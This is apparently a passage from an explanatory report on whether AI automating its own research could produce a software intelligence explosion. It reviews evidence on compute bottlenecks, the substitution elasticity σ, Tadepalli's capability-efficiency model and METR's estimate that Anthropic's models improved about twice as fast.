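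Which result applies depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and that can't be determined from the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make experimental compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

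The optimistic result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, while the estimate based on frontier experiments stayed near zero. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### The compute behind past advances

A more direct approach is to measure the compute researchers used for each advance. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations in pretraining, the main training run, that went into the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The experiments behind the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. A typical notable model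 of 2023 took over 300 times as much compute to train.

Researchers could have made about half of the 36 innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100s, a chip common in 2024. Nine took almost no operations to develop because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that the result was still good. But some of these needed many chips at once. One method for spreading training across chips was developed on hardware almost 600 times as fast as the transformer team's machine.

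These results suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of chips could still find many improvements. But Barnett's totals leave out unpublished failed attempts and most later large-scale tests, either of which could have taken far more compute than the experiments in the paper. The count also treats all innovations as equal, although a few probably account for most of the gain. On the other hand, researchers might have managed with less compute if they had needed to save it.

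In Barnett's data, the compute used for innovations that took a significant number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of compute fell. This may be because the remaining improvements are harder to find in small experiments, or because researchers who have more chips use them. Only the first explanation would imply a problem for a self-improvement loop on fixed hardware, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

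### Gains that need more hardware

An improvement that takes little compute to find may still need a lot of compute to be useful. For example, the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two formulas. The usual one is C = A × T, where C is what the AI system can do, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to make use of them. Let A and T both start at 100, so that C is 10,000 in either case:

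| Change | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| A and T both rise to 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Only A rises to 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The formulas give the same results as long as algorithms and compute improve together, so past data in which both grew steadily can't show which formula is right. Their results differ only when hardware stops growing, as in a software intelligence explosion.

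How much of the historical rate would disappear is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues found that gains independent of scale amounted to a factor of 2.6 from 2012 to 2023, which Tadepalli calculates is about 9% a year. The historical estimate by Ho and colleagues corresponds to about 170% a year.

The real loss would probably be smaller than the gap between these rates. A company that stopped adding chips today would still have enormous computers and could benefit from any new method that works well at that scale. Better data and improvements after pretraining, which the experiments mostly left out, could also help. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many methods suited to large scales because they expected to have more compute every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of the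 chips they had.

### Ways around the compute limit

Experiments can be smaller than the systems they are meant to improve. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a company can run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. Developers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from small runs. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion is possible. The number of experiments rises 1,000-fold once, then stays the same while the AI workforce keeps growing. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. This is harder when a method's benefit depends on scale, because small tests can favor the wrong method.

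AI researchers might also choose their experiments better. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, a researcher who can skip half of the failures gets nearly twice as many improvements from the same chips. Skipping all of the failures would give 20 times as many. Any further gain would require learning more from each successful experiment. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI systems can already predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work.

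More efficient training also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a team wants to test an idea on a model with the abilities of GPT-2, every doubling of training efficiency lets it run twice as many tests. This benefit disappears if the tests have to be as large as the largest training runs. A method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given ability doesn't reduce the number of operations in a full-scale run on the same chips, so a company that uses it gets a better model from each run but can't do more runs.

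The remaining option is to shift work away from whatever is scarce. A laboratory short of experimental compute can put more effort into faster implementations, mathematical analysis or better tools around a finished model. It can also divide its chips differently between running experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. With a fixed number of chips, every chip that runs a coding agent is one fewer for experiments, so moving chips to agents helps only while additional AI labor is worth more than additional experiments.

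All of these options are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they would help. Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper approach would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a great deal, σ is probably low.

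### Capability and efficiency

Most models of a software intelligence explosion treat AI labor as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, weighted by the hours people need for them. Efficiency is the amount of work AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks, and it includes doing the same task better.

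With fixed numbers of people and chips, research capacity is limited both by how much AI labor the chips can supply and by which tasks AI can do. If the chips can supply nine times as much labor as the human staff, capacity can't grow more than tenfold, even if AI can do nearly every task. The tasks that only people can do also limit it, as in the ten-task example. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labor raises research capacity only 6-fold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, since extra gains in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other.

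Tadepalli estimates a return for each, in the same sense as r. For efficiency, four published estimates together give a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these factors (0.92 / 0.86) gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon for a 50% success rate, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. To roughly estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks, Tadepalli uses the 96 tasks for which METR timed skilled professionals. On that basis, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. If people still have to do 20% of the work, one doubling reduces this to 8% and another to about 3%. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest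 to more compute. The resulting return is 3.45, measured in doublings of the ceiling that human-only tasks impose.

These inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability does | 37% |
| Only efficiency does | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

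The 49% depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but they occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The four estimates behind the efficiency input range from the scale-independent 9% a year to a 3.2-fold yearly gain, which comes from the falling prices of open models, adjusted for better hardware.

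The model leaves out experimental compute, so its results apply only if experiments don't become the bottleneck. The figure for research effort also counts only staff. If it included experimental compute, using the 3.2-fold yearly growth in combined effort that Ho and Whitfill calculated for OpenAI, the return for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to 0.79. The capability estimate may also be too high, because it assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Choosing a research direction may stay difficult even when AI can complete much longer programming tasks.

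### How much AI speeds up research today

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Readers can check little of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to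 benchmarks less than other companies do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said in a public report that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report.

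Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the late 2025 acceleration, but it thinks other causes besides AI research probably played a large part. The industry-wide acceleration that coincided with reasoning models was similar in size, at 90% by Epoch AI's estimate, so a new training method alone may be able to produce an acceleration this large. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that most of the speedup at Anthropic came from AI assisting human researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

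Cunningham and colleagues collect measurements for particular kinds of work, which are as uneven as the invented figures for the five research tasks:

| Work | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| Optimizing programs | recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours |
| Complex debugging | recent models had low success rates |
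| Research decisions | Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time |
| Overall productivity, by workers' own estimates | 1.4 to 2 times as high in a METR survey, about 4 times as high at Anthropic |

An eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an eightfold increase in research. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means that they now produce more code relative to other work, perhaps by testing more ideas or by writing code that is worth less. If σ is 1, they still spend half their time coding, and their research output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that individual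 researchers have become more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

The workers' own estimates are weaker evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a similar staff survey's small sample and wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Cunningham and colleagues also use their model to estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each additional point on the capabilities index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

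Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the current gain even further below the threshold. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. They therefore don't rule out reaching the threshold soon. Their calculation assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If some past gains depended on growing compute, the threshold on fixed hardware would be higher than 15%.
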